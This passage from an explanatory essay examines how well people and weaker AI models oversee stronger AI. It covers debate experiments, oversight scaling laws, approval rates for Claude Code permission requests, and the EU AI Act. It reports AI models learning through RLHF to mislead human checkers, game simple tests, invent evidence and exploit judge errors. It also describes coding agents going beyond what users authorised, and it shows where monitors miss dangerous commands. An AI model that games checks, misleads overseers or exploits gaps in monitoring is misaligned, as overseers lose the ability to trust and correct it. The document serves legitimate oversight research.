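Suppose an experiment found that the judges who refuse 7% of applications catch half of the faulty ones and wrongly refuse 2% of the good ones. About 10% of applications would then be faulty, and the judges would wrongly approve about 52 of every 1,000 applications. But if they were unusually alert during the experiment and normally catch only 30% of the faulty ones, about 18% of applications would be faulty, and the judges would wrongly approve about 125 of every 1,000. Overestimating the catch rate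 therefore makes both the judges and the police look better than they are.

Researchers can count some real faults afterwards from written records. Westbrook's team could compare each dose with the patient's chart. Researchers can also check published papers for information that should have been reported. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study of real randomised trials in which peer reviewers had found only a fifth of these omissions, which is no better than the results with planted errors. But a missing detail is easier to count than a mistaken conclusion, so these studies measure the simplest faults best.

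The breast-screening experiment avoided much of the trade-off by planting known cases in real work. This is possible only if someone can stop a planted fault before it does harm. An editor can withdraw a fake paper, and software can block a planted dangerous command after a person approves it. A hospital can't let a nurse give a child the wrong dose to see whether her colleague notices, so hospitals use simulations.

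Researchers also can't plant kinds of fault they don't understand. Schroter's team could put biased randomisation into a paper because they knew what it looked like. In 1960 nobody could have tested drug reviewers by planting evidence of thalidomide's effect on unborn children, because nobody knew about the effect. If an AI worker is more capable than the people designing the test, its most serious faults may be ones they wouldn't think to plant.

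## Experiments in which people and weak models judge stronger AI

Researchers can't directly test how people would oversee an AI system that knows more than everyone, but they can choose overseers who know less than the AI. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed this design in 2021. It is called sandwiching because the AI's knowledge falls between that of its overseers and that of experts. The overseers try to get reliable work out of the AI without expert help, and experts then grade the result. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model that has learned from both good research and nonsense.

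Anthropic tried a simplified version in 2022, using an answer key in place of the experts. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with four options while chatting with an AI assistant. Some questions came from specialised exams, and others were about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which participants had five minutes to search.

| Share answered correctly | Exam questions | Story questions |
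|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| AI alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| AI alone, best method tried | 66% | 67% |
| People with the AI | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (estimates) | 90% | about 94% |

That AI was far weaker than today's, and the human results come from only eight people. The researchers hired ten but excluded one from each task who did so well alone that there was no competence gap to study. They also showed participants the right answer after each question, which real overseers rarely see. Even with this feedback, the participants' combined vote on an exam question was wrong 19% of the time when it reached the highest possible confidence.

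### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

People and AI together did better than either alone. But a person could get the same result without judging the AI's reasoning, by answering the questions she knows and accepting the AI's answers to the others, so the result doesn't by itself establish successful oversight.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the 2022 data and found signs of this strategy on the exam questions. Participants sent the AI an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Longer conversations might have gone better if careful questioning had been exposing the AI's errors. But people probably also talk longer about harder questions, so the pattern is consistent with the simple strategy but doesn't prove that anyone used it. On the story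 questions, conversation length made no difference.

A rough calculation indicates how much the strategy could achieve. Suppose that people working alone either know an answer or guess among the four options. To score 57% on the exam questions, they must know about 43% of the answers. If they accept the AI's answer to all the others, and it is right 57% of the time on those too, they will score about 76%, close to the 75% that the real participants scored.

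For the story questions, the same calculation gives 72%, and the participants scored 77%. They may have done better than the strategy would because they could check the AI's answers against the story. Several asked the AI for a quotation and then searched the story for the passage.

A person who answers the easy questions herself and defers to the AI on the rest adds something only while she knows things the AI doesn't.

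### When accepting everything beats checking

Recchia's team therefore chose subjects that few participants would know: contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. In their first study, 192 people each answered four questions with two options each. For each question, they gave their own answer first and then questioned an AI model, GPT-3.5, for as long as they liked. When the researchers had asked the model the same questions directly, it had answered exactly three of each person's four correctly. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right.

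They were right 55% of the time before talking to the AI and 71% afterwards. The AI alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better to accept all its answers without asking anything.

This happened even though participants caught a fair number of the AI's errors. Each had one question that the AI had originally answered wrong, and 72 of the 192 (38%) got it right. The group's overall accuracy implies that they also rejected about 18% of the AI's right answers. Out of every 100 questions, they corrected about 9 of the AI's 25 wrong answers and changed about 13 of its 75 right answers to wrong ones.

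When there are only two options, rejecting the AI's answer means choosing the other one. If *p* is the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of right answers that the overseer rejects, checking beats accepting everything only if

$$pc > (1-p)f$$

For checking to improve the results, the catch rate has to be more than three times the rate of wrongful rejections if the AI is wrong a quarter of the time, and more than 99 times that rate if the AI is wrong 1% of the time. In the 1% case, an overseer who caught every fault but rejected 2% of the good answers would make the results worse. The formula treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which is reasonable for a quiz. If missing a fault could kill someone and a wrongful rejection causes an hour's delay, checking can be worthwhile at a far lower catch rate.

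Luck also contributed to the 38%, since in 20 of the 72 cases the AI had switched to the right answer by the time the participant asked. In another 40, participants caught the AI contradicting itself or worked out the answer from what it told them. The researchers had suggested that participants reset the conversation and ask again, because the AI tended to stick to its earlier mistakes within a single chat. Recchia and colleagues doubt that this will work on an AI that lies competently or is consistently mistaken, because it would leave few contradictions to find.

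Half the participants first read two arguments by the AI, one for each answer. Their final answers were 73% accurate, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But they followed the AI less readily, and they were more accurate on the questions it got wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that last comparison, so it needs repeating.

### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

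Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. An overseer who expects the AI to be right, usually with good reason, is prone to both.

The second study gave overseers much better conditions. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Participants estimated how likely each option was to be right before seeing GPT-4's answer, after seeing it, and after their research. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, and participants knew that they were usually but not always right. Half the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer.

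On average, the research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. They finished with 74% of questions right, or 73% if they had the list. Paying a later group $15 for each right answer didn't remove the effect.

A wrong answer usually contains many true statements. An AI might describe three rules of contract law correctly and misapply the fourth. Someone who looks up the first three will find them correct, and may trust the AI's conclusion more without having checked the step that failed. Recchia and colleagues suggest that something like this happened. It's also possible that a web search misleads most people on some of the questions, whatever an AI has told them first.

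Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer, and they too averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study, and another two scored 50% and 58%. The scores of people who saw the AI's answer clustered much more closely around the AI's own 75%. Seeing the answer may have helped the weakest researchers and held back the strongest, though ten people are too few to be sure.

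Recording a first impression before they saw the AI's answer didn't protect the freelancers. They might have done better if they had finished their research first, like a second nurse who works out the dose before hearing her colleague's figure. But an overseer can often guess the AI's answer in advance. If she has to decide whether a system is safe to release, she knows that its answer will probably be that it is safe, and that her employer hopes so too.

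### One adviser or two

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge. Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser. Half the time, they assign the adviser to argue for the wrong answer, and the judge doesn't know when.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used skilled people, many of them from New York University's debate team, as stand-ins for future AI. The debaters had read a short story that the judge hadn't, and they could show the judge short passages, which the software marked as genuine. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. The debates were also about a third shorter and revealed only 3.5% of the story on average.

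Advisers who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge never got the decisive passage from a dishonest adviser. In a debate, the opponent can quote that passage. When judges got debates wrong, the honest debater had often overlooked useful evidence. In a quarter of those debates, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

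With GPT-4 arguing instead of people, debate had no advantage. GPT-4 argued unconvincingly for wrong answers, and judges were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported better results from a newer model, after generating 16 versions of each argument and keeping the most persuasive. Human judges scored 88% with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help.

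Both experiments created the competence gap by hiding the story from the judges. The judges could read as well as anyone, so they lacked information more than skill, and a genuine quotation was enough to supply it. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could have made up a different story in which its answer was right. An accurate quotation from a proof won't much help an overseer who can't follow the mathematics.

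### Why a persuasive adviser makes the judge worse

Khan's team also varied how persuasive the AI was, using other AI models as judges. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, but more persuasive lone advisers made them less accurate.

Let *h* be the share of right answers that the judge accepts from a lone adviser, and *d* the share of wrong answers. Since the adviser defends each kind half the time,

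$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{h + (1-d)}{2}$$

The term 1 − *d* is the judge's catch rate. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, which makes her 80% accurate. A more persuasive adviser might raise those rates to 95% and 60%. The increase is larger for wrong answers because she already accepted most of the right ones. Her accuracy falls to 67.5%, while her approval rate rises from 60% to 77.5%. If an adviser could persuade her of anything, she would be right exactly half the time.

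In a debate both sides become more persuasive, so the effects partly cancel. In Khan's experiments the honest side gained more, perhaps because the stories contained more good evidence for the right answer. The dishonest side might gain more in a field where the right answer is technical and the wrong one is intuitive.

Persuasion does less damage if the adviser is nearly always right. A judge who always believes an adviser that is 99% accurate will be 99% accurate herself. But she is no longer a check on the adviser, and if it becomes dishonest, she will believe its false claims too.

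### Fairer comparisons and stronger models

Developers don't assign their AI systems the wrong answer half the time, as some consultancy experiments do. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that forcing an adviser to defend an answer it wouldn't endorse can make consultancy artificially weak, which makes debate look better by comparison.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran both kinds of comparison on nine sets of questions, with weaker AI models as judges. Debate beat the usual form of consultancy on all nine. But compared with a judge answering alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. On questions in mathematics, logic and science, where the debaters' advantage was skill, it helped a little or not at all.

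In a later version of the experiment, the adviser chose which answer to defend. The judge found the adviser equally convincing whether that answer was right or wrong, which is ritual approval in the strict sense. When an opponent argued back, the judge became much better at rejecting wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

More recent experiments have tested debate on people who already hold an opinion. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy, whether they began with mainstream or sceptical views. Consultancy also raised confidence more than debate did among people with mainstream views who stayed wrong.

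*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and a stronger AI, Claude Opus 4.5. The claims were about unfamiliar science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life", and about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. The AI's advantage was its knowledge and skill at arguing, not access to a text hidden from the participants. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after.

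| Study | Who argued | Accuracy after consultancy | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 78% | 88% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 58% |

The 2026 result is less encouraging than it first looks. The debate group happened to start ten points lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. The groups finished nine points apart, and with about 100 people in each experiment, that gap could be due to chance. Judges who had read a debate were still wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

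Several weaker AI models judged the same claims, and most of the commercial ones were right about 85% to 93% of the time before reading any debate. A person who believed one of these models' answers would have done far better than the people who judged debates. Debate's inventors designed it as a safeguard against a dishonest AI, and this result is no objection to that use. But while models are mostly honest, an overseer who uses debate may be much less accurate in order to get that protection. Debate didn't reliably help the AI judges either. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while that of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72% to 48%.

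Combining several people's judgements worked better than relying on one. When Carro and colleagues pooled the votes of people who had read a debate, giving more weight to confident votes, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other added nothing. Discussion can make judges less independent and may lead them to the wrong answer. In panels of seven copies of one AI model, judges who were right but outnumbered changed their minds 16.5% of the time, compared with 8.6% for outnumbered judges who were wrong. In panels that mixed different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, so discussion favoured the correct answer.

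### How oversight changes as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how quickly oversight fails as the overseen AI pulls ahead. They used Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results. If the overseer's rating is *E*<sub>G</sub> and the rating of the AI trying to evade her is *E*<sub>H</sub>, her chance of winning is

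$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

Two equally rated players each have a 50% chance of winning. A player rated 400 points lower than the opponent has about a 9% chance, and one rated 800 points lower has about a 1% chance.

The researchers had AI models of different strengths play both roles in four games and rated each model separately in each role. They compared these ratings with the models' general ratings from a website where people vote for the better of two answers. A gap in general ability needn't produce the same gap in every game. At noughts and crosses, for example, a careful child can draw with any opponent, however intelligent.

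| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the side telling the truth | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer among six players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate seems much safer than the other games, but its 51.7% win rate is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random.

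The estimates also assume the best available use of nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. Each step has a smaller gap, but every step must succeed. If two steps each have a 60% chance of success, the chance that both succeed is only 36%. Extra steps help most in games where overseers gain more from general ability than evaders do. In the backdoor game the evaders gained more, mainly because stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked, though these were no harder to spot.

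These percentages shouldn't be read as the chance of controlling a real AI system. The researchers extended straight lines through their results and assumed that stronger models would stay on them. No people played as overseers. The evading models misbehaved because they were instructed to, and in the wargame they only described an escape, and another AI decided whether it had worked. Many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a human programmer. A real overseer might also have options that the games don't allow, such as demanding a proof or checking with an outside party, as the regulators investigating Madoff could have done.

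Some of the omissions make the estimates too optimistic. Multiplying the chances for each step assumes that the steps are independent, but an AI with a hidden flaw that its overseer missed may oversee the next AI badly. Real oversight also has to work repeatedly. If each round has a 1% chance of an irreversible failure, and the rounds are independent, the chance of getting through 69 rounds safely is about 50%.

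### When approval trains the worker

The judges' decisions in all these experiments left the AI unchanged, whereas in RLHF developers use such decisions to train the next version. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cited earlier for finding that approval rose while correctness barely changed, also measured how this training affected people's ability to catch wrong answers. On story questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of errors people caught fell from 59% to 35% in one set-up and from 53% to 30% in the other. For programs, it fell by 18 percentage points. Since the questions were the same, the drop can't be due to harder ones.

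The programming experiment shows how this can happen without anyone intending it. The researchers noticed that people checked a program by running two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests. The model learned to write programs that passed simple tests but failed others. Its programs also became harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors people look for. On the story questions, the model learned to invent evidence or pick only the evidence that suited its answer.

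These were small models, and the checkers had only three minutes for a story question and ten for a program, so they might have caught more errors with more time. But a method that had almost perfectly detected a model deliberately trained to write flawed code did no better than chance on these models. Faults that researchers plant may therefore be a poor guide to the ones that training produces by accident.

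Human workers also try to win approval. BP's engineers could learn which rules the regulator enforced, and some police officers in Utah waited for a more favourable judge. But an engineer's professional training, colleagues and concern for his reputation also influence his work, and getting one more permit signed barely changes how he works. RLHF, by contrast, adjusts the model to fit thousands of judgements, which changes how every copy behaves. Approving a model's work in everyday use changes the model only if the developer later trains on that approval.

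Replacing human raters with an AI doesn't remove the problem. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes a model trained on mathematics problems with a weaker model as its judge. The trained model soon learned to exploit the judge's errors, and its real performance got worse. When the researchers added a critic that argued against the model's answers, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the model became more accurate. The critic also needed limits, because it was trained on the judge's decisions and could learn to win by fooling the judge instead of finding real mistakes.

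## How people approve AI work in daily use

Many programmers now approve AI work dozens of times a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, reads files, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, the user must approve many of these commands before they run. A command that deletes a database might come right after one that installs a harmless package.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). But they reject 39% of plans, in which the tool sets out what it intends to do before it starts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched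 off.

Anthropic suspects that many users approve by reflex. The 97% doesn't prove this, because most commands are harmless, so the company planted a fault.

### One dangerous command

A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were joining a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

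The testers refused the command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier behind its "auto mode", an AI model that reviews commands in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's catch rate stayed flat. Testers may have come to expect harmless requests after seeing many in a row, as in the low-prevalence effect. But the testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who read least from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous commands at random.

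Anthropic has an interest in this result. It published the study a week before making auto mode the default, to explain the change, and its tool gets more done when nobody has to approve each step. By the company's count, business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so a deleted database wouldn't have harmed them, and a programmer working on her employer's live system might read more carefully. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, and the command was meant to be obviously dangerous. Even if real users caught it three times as often as the testers did, they would still miss it almost 60% of the time.

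The published results don't include how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that an earlier version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by the company's own staff. The tool usually responds to a block by trying another way, so a wrongful refusal does little harm.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work, an AI model graded the harm, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions.

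### How much a person adds to the classifier

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and that people refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together they would have stopped 943 commands. Adding a person to the classifier therefore raises the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

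If people and the classifier missed dangerous commands independently, people would have caught about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 that got past the classifier. They caught 6 (5%), so the misses were dependent. In the formula from the nuclear handbook, *d* would be about 0.6, above the level the handbook calls "high". Some dangerous commands may look innocent to both people and AI models.

A gap this large would rarely arise by chance if the tests were all independent. But Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, a single command that fooled nearly everyone could account for much of the dependence.

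If each session had 50 requests, people would have to read nearly 9,000 requests for each of those 6 dangerous commands that only they caught. Dangerous commands are probably far rarer in ordinary work than in the experiment, so people there would have to read even more. It makes more sense to save people's attention for doubtful cases. Auto mode does a little of this, because the tool goes back to asking the user after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

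### Commands that only the user can judge

The planted command was dangerous no matter who had asked for it, but in real use, whether an action is a fault often depends on what the user wanted. In one example adapted from Anthropic's log of incidents, a user asked the tool to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The tool set out to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own machine.

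Anthropic tested the earlier version of the classifier on 52 real cases in which the tool had gone beyond what the user authorised, and the classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to.

Unlike a real user, the testers didn't know what the user had meant, so the experiment probably understates what an attentive user could add. Some of the 52 cases were in the collection only because an employee had refused the action, so people do catch some of them.

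Anthropic wrote in the earlier post that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully checks every action, and it still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice is sensible for people who can stay careful, but the fall from 17% to 5% suggests that few can do so through a long session.

The classifier also has one protection that Microsoft's escorts lacked. It receives the user's messages and the commands but not the tool's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't get a command approved. Hiding the explanations from human overseers would protect them in the same way, but many would then have no idea what the command was for.

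### Why people reject plans

Users reject plans thirteen times as often as commands. Nobody has tested why, but the most plausible explanation is that the competence gap between user and tool is smaller for plans. A user who can't predict what a command will do to a server can still see that a plan describes a different feature from the one she wanted.

Timing may matter too, because the user sees a plan before the work starts, while she is still thinking about the task, but a permission request interrupts whatever she has moved on to. Rejecting a plan is also an easy way to give further instructions, while refusing a command may just stall the job.

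Part of the difference could arise because users dislike four plans in ten and almost none of the commands, even if they read both with equal care. The 39% doesn't show that users would notice a dangerous step in a plan they otherwise liked. Anthropic could test this by planting a dangerous step in such a plan and checking whether users notice it.

A survey of 203 developers who use AI coding agents offers some support for the first explanation. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (November 2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked them why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% said they stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. People seem to watch mainly for departures from what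 they wanted, and a plan makes those easy to see.

### Careful with code, less careful with commands

Developers in the same survey reported how often they approved seven types of action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands, without close review. Sixty-four percent said they often did so for at least one type.

Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the AI's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference could easily be due to chance. But a command can delete data or send a password to a stranger without leaving any trace in the code they review later.

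Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of what has changed) were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. A permission request could do something similar by listing the files a command would delete, though no one has yet shown that this would raise the catch rate.

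Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving AI agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more requests. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving more actions without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action.

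The respondents were volunteers reporting their own habits, and they don't represent developers in general. The researchers discarded almost two-thirds of the 583 responses, many because they were completed implausibly fast. Approving without close review can be reasonable if the action is familiar or easy to undo. Still, half of the respondents admitted that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and people are unlikely to exaggerate that.

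Only 20% kept or audited a log of what their agents did. When asked what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, 59% of those who answered wanted limits on what agents can do, a better view of their actions, or ways to undo those actions.

### Reviewers who approve more over time

People may also review code less carefully with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines pull requests that AI agents submitted to public software projects between January and July 2025. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared program that someone reviews before the project accepts it. The study covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests, and compares their earliest reviews with their latest.

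| | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The remaining reviews contained only comments. Even at the end, reviewers were far from approving everything. About half of them (52%) approved more often in the second half of their reviews than in the first, 28% approved less often, and the rest didn't change.

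Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this best, meaning that reviewers looked less closely after many uneventful reviews. The obvious alternative is that the code got better. Developers updated all four main agents during 2025, and reviewers should approve more of an agent's code as its quality improves.

The fall in comments doesn't settle whether reviewers inspected the work less thoroughly. The researchers point out that reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most, and argue that people who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting as thoroughly. But many comments point out problems, so reviewers would also write fewer if there were fewer problems.

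In the same projects, the approval rate for AI pull requests rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, while the rate for human pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. Reviewers therefore weren't becoming more lenient about everything, but this comparison doesn't show whether they became more lenient toward AI code or the AI code got better.

Approvals rose with the number of reviews a person had done and hardly at all with the date, which is stronger evidence for habituation. If updates to the agents had caused the rise, the date should have mattered more. But reviewers who also assigned the work may have learned to give agents clearer instructions or more suitable tasks, which would improve the code as they gained experience.

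Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of the code's quality. Counting the bugs that later turned up in approved code would help distinguish the two explanations, and planting faults in early and late reviews would help more. Both explanations could also be true, because reviewers have less incentive to check a better worker.

### Whether overseers lose their skill

An overseer who relies on AI may also get worse at the work itself. Colonoscopy is a good way to study this because doctors can do it with or without AI, and hospitals record what the doctors find. The AI marks possible growths on the screen. If it overlooks one, only the doctor can find it.

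*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study. In that study, reported in 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced it. The doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after.

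The fall was unlikely to be due to chance, but the study wasn't a randomised trial. The doctors may have seen different kinds of patients in the second period, or something else may have changed.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before AI and 27.2% after it. For the seven less experienced doctors, the share was 31.9% before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% after. Neither group's rate changed significantly from before AI to after it, once the researchers allowed for differences between individual doctors.

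For the experienced doctors, the Norwegian data are compatible with anything from a 24% drop to a 12% rise in the odds of finding a polyp after working with AI. The Polish estimate was a 31% drop in the odds of finding an adenoma. The Norwegian results are therefore evidence against a loss that large, but they can't exclude a smaller one. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it. They may never have relied on it much, in which case they had little reason to lose skill.

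Looking for polyps is a narrow skill, and the doctors in both studies kept doing colonoscopies themselves. People who hand over whole tasks might lose more. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, imagines a lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years instead of writing any, and asks when she would lose the ability to notice a missing clause. It recommends that such people regularly work without AI, as pilots fly without autopilot. This is a reasonable precaution, though the article has no data on lawyers.

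Even overseers who keep their skills through practice can still fall behind as AI improves. The same article cites GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions on which human experts score about 65%. The best AI model scored 39% in late 2023 and about 94% in 2026.

### Laws that require a competent overseer

The European Union's AI Act will make competent oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Providers must also supply the system in a way that enables overseers to stay aware of automation bias.

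Organisations that use such systems must also assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", as well as the necessary support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The two articles cover skill, information and authority, but neither sets a minimum catch rate or requires anyone to measure one. An employer could therefore meet the competence rule on paper, much as Microsoft's contractors met the rule about "technically qualified" escorts.

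A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Requiring separate checks is valuable, given how few second nurses worked out a dose for themselves, but the checks aren't fully independent if both people compare the same blurry photographs.

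None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Most systems already in use by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The July regulation also weakened a general duty to train staff, so that organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure that they understand it well enough.

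The duty about automation bias may achieve little. In the developer survey, people who knew of problems with AI agents reported approving work less carefully, and studies have found that automation bias persists despite both training and explicit instructions to verify. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law focuses on the companies that provide AI systems and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can warn users about over-reliance, but the employer decides how many cases they must approve per hour.

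### False assurance

Such laws could do harm if they persuade people that someone is catching the faults. Green (2021) made this argument in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, before the EU adopted the AI Act. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Seven of them demanded "meaningful" human involvement, but none gave a standard for judging whether oversight was meaningful.

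Green's first objection is that most research finds people unable to do what these policies ask. People follow bad recommendations and override good ones. Explaining how an algorithm reached its answer sometimes makes people trust it more even when it is wrong.

The second objection is that the policies then make flawed algorithms look safe enough to adopt, and shift the blame to their operators. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The three companies behind the system blamed its users, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective should have checked the match, but the chief and the companies had chosen to rely on him to catch almost constant errors.

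Some official guidance treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that nobody is really overseeing it. But the approval rate doesn't measure how many of the algorithm's errors an official catches. An official could pass such a test by overriding good recommendations. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants, which kept more people in jail.

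Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, which nobody can check at the time of the decision. An overseer is more likely to catch a fault she can see, such as a command that deletes the wrong folder. Green also cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The claim that people can't oversee algorithms is therefore too broad, but the warning about false assurance applies to any organisation that relies on human approval without measuring which errors people catch.

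Green would keep people involved in decisions that use algorithms, but would require a government agency to publish its reasons for using an algorithm, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and win public approval before adopting it. The timing of approval matters, because FedRAMP's reviewers found it hard to refuse a Microsoft product that agencies already depended on.

An agency could publish evidence like Anthropic's experiment. People who can't read code can understand that testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands, although they would need an expert to tell them whether those were the right commands to test.
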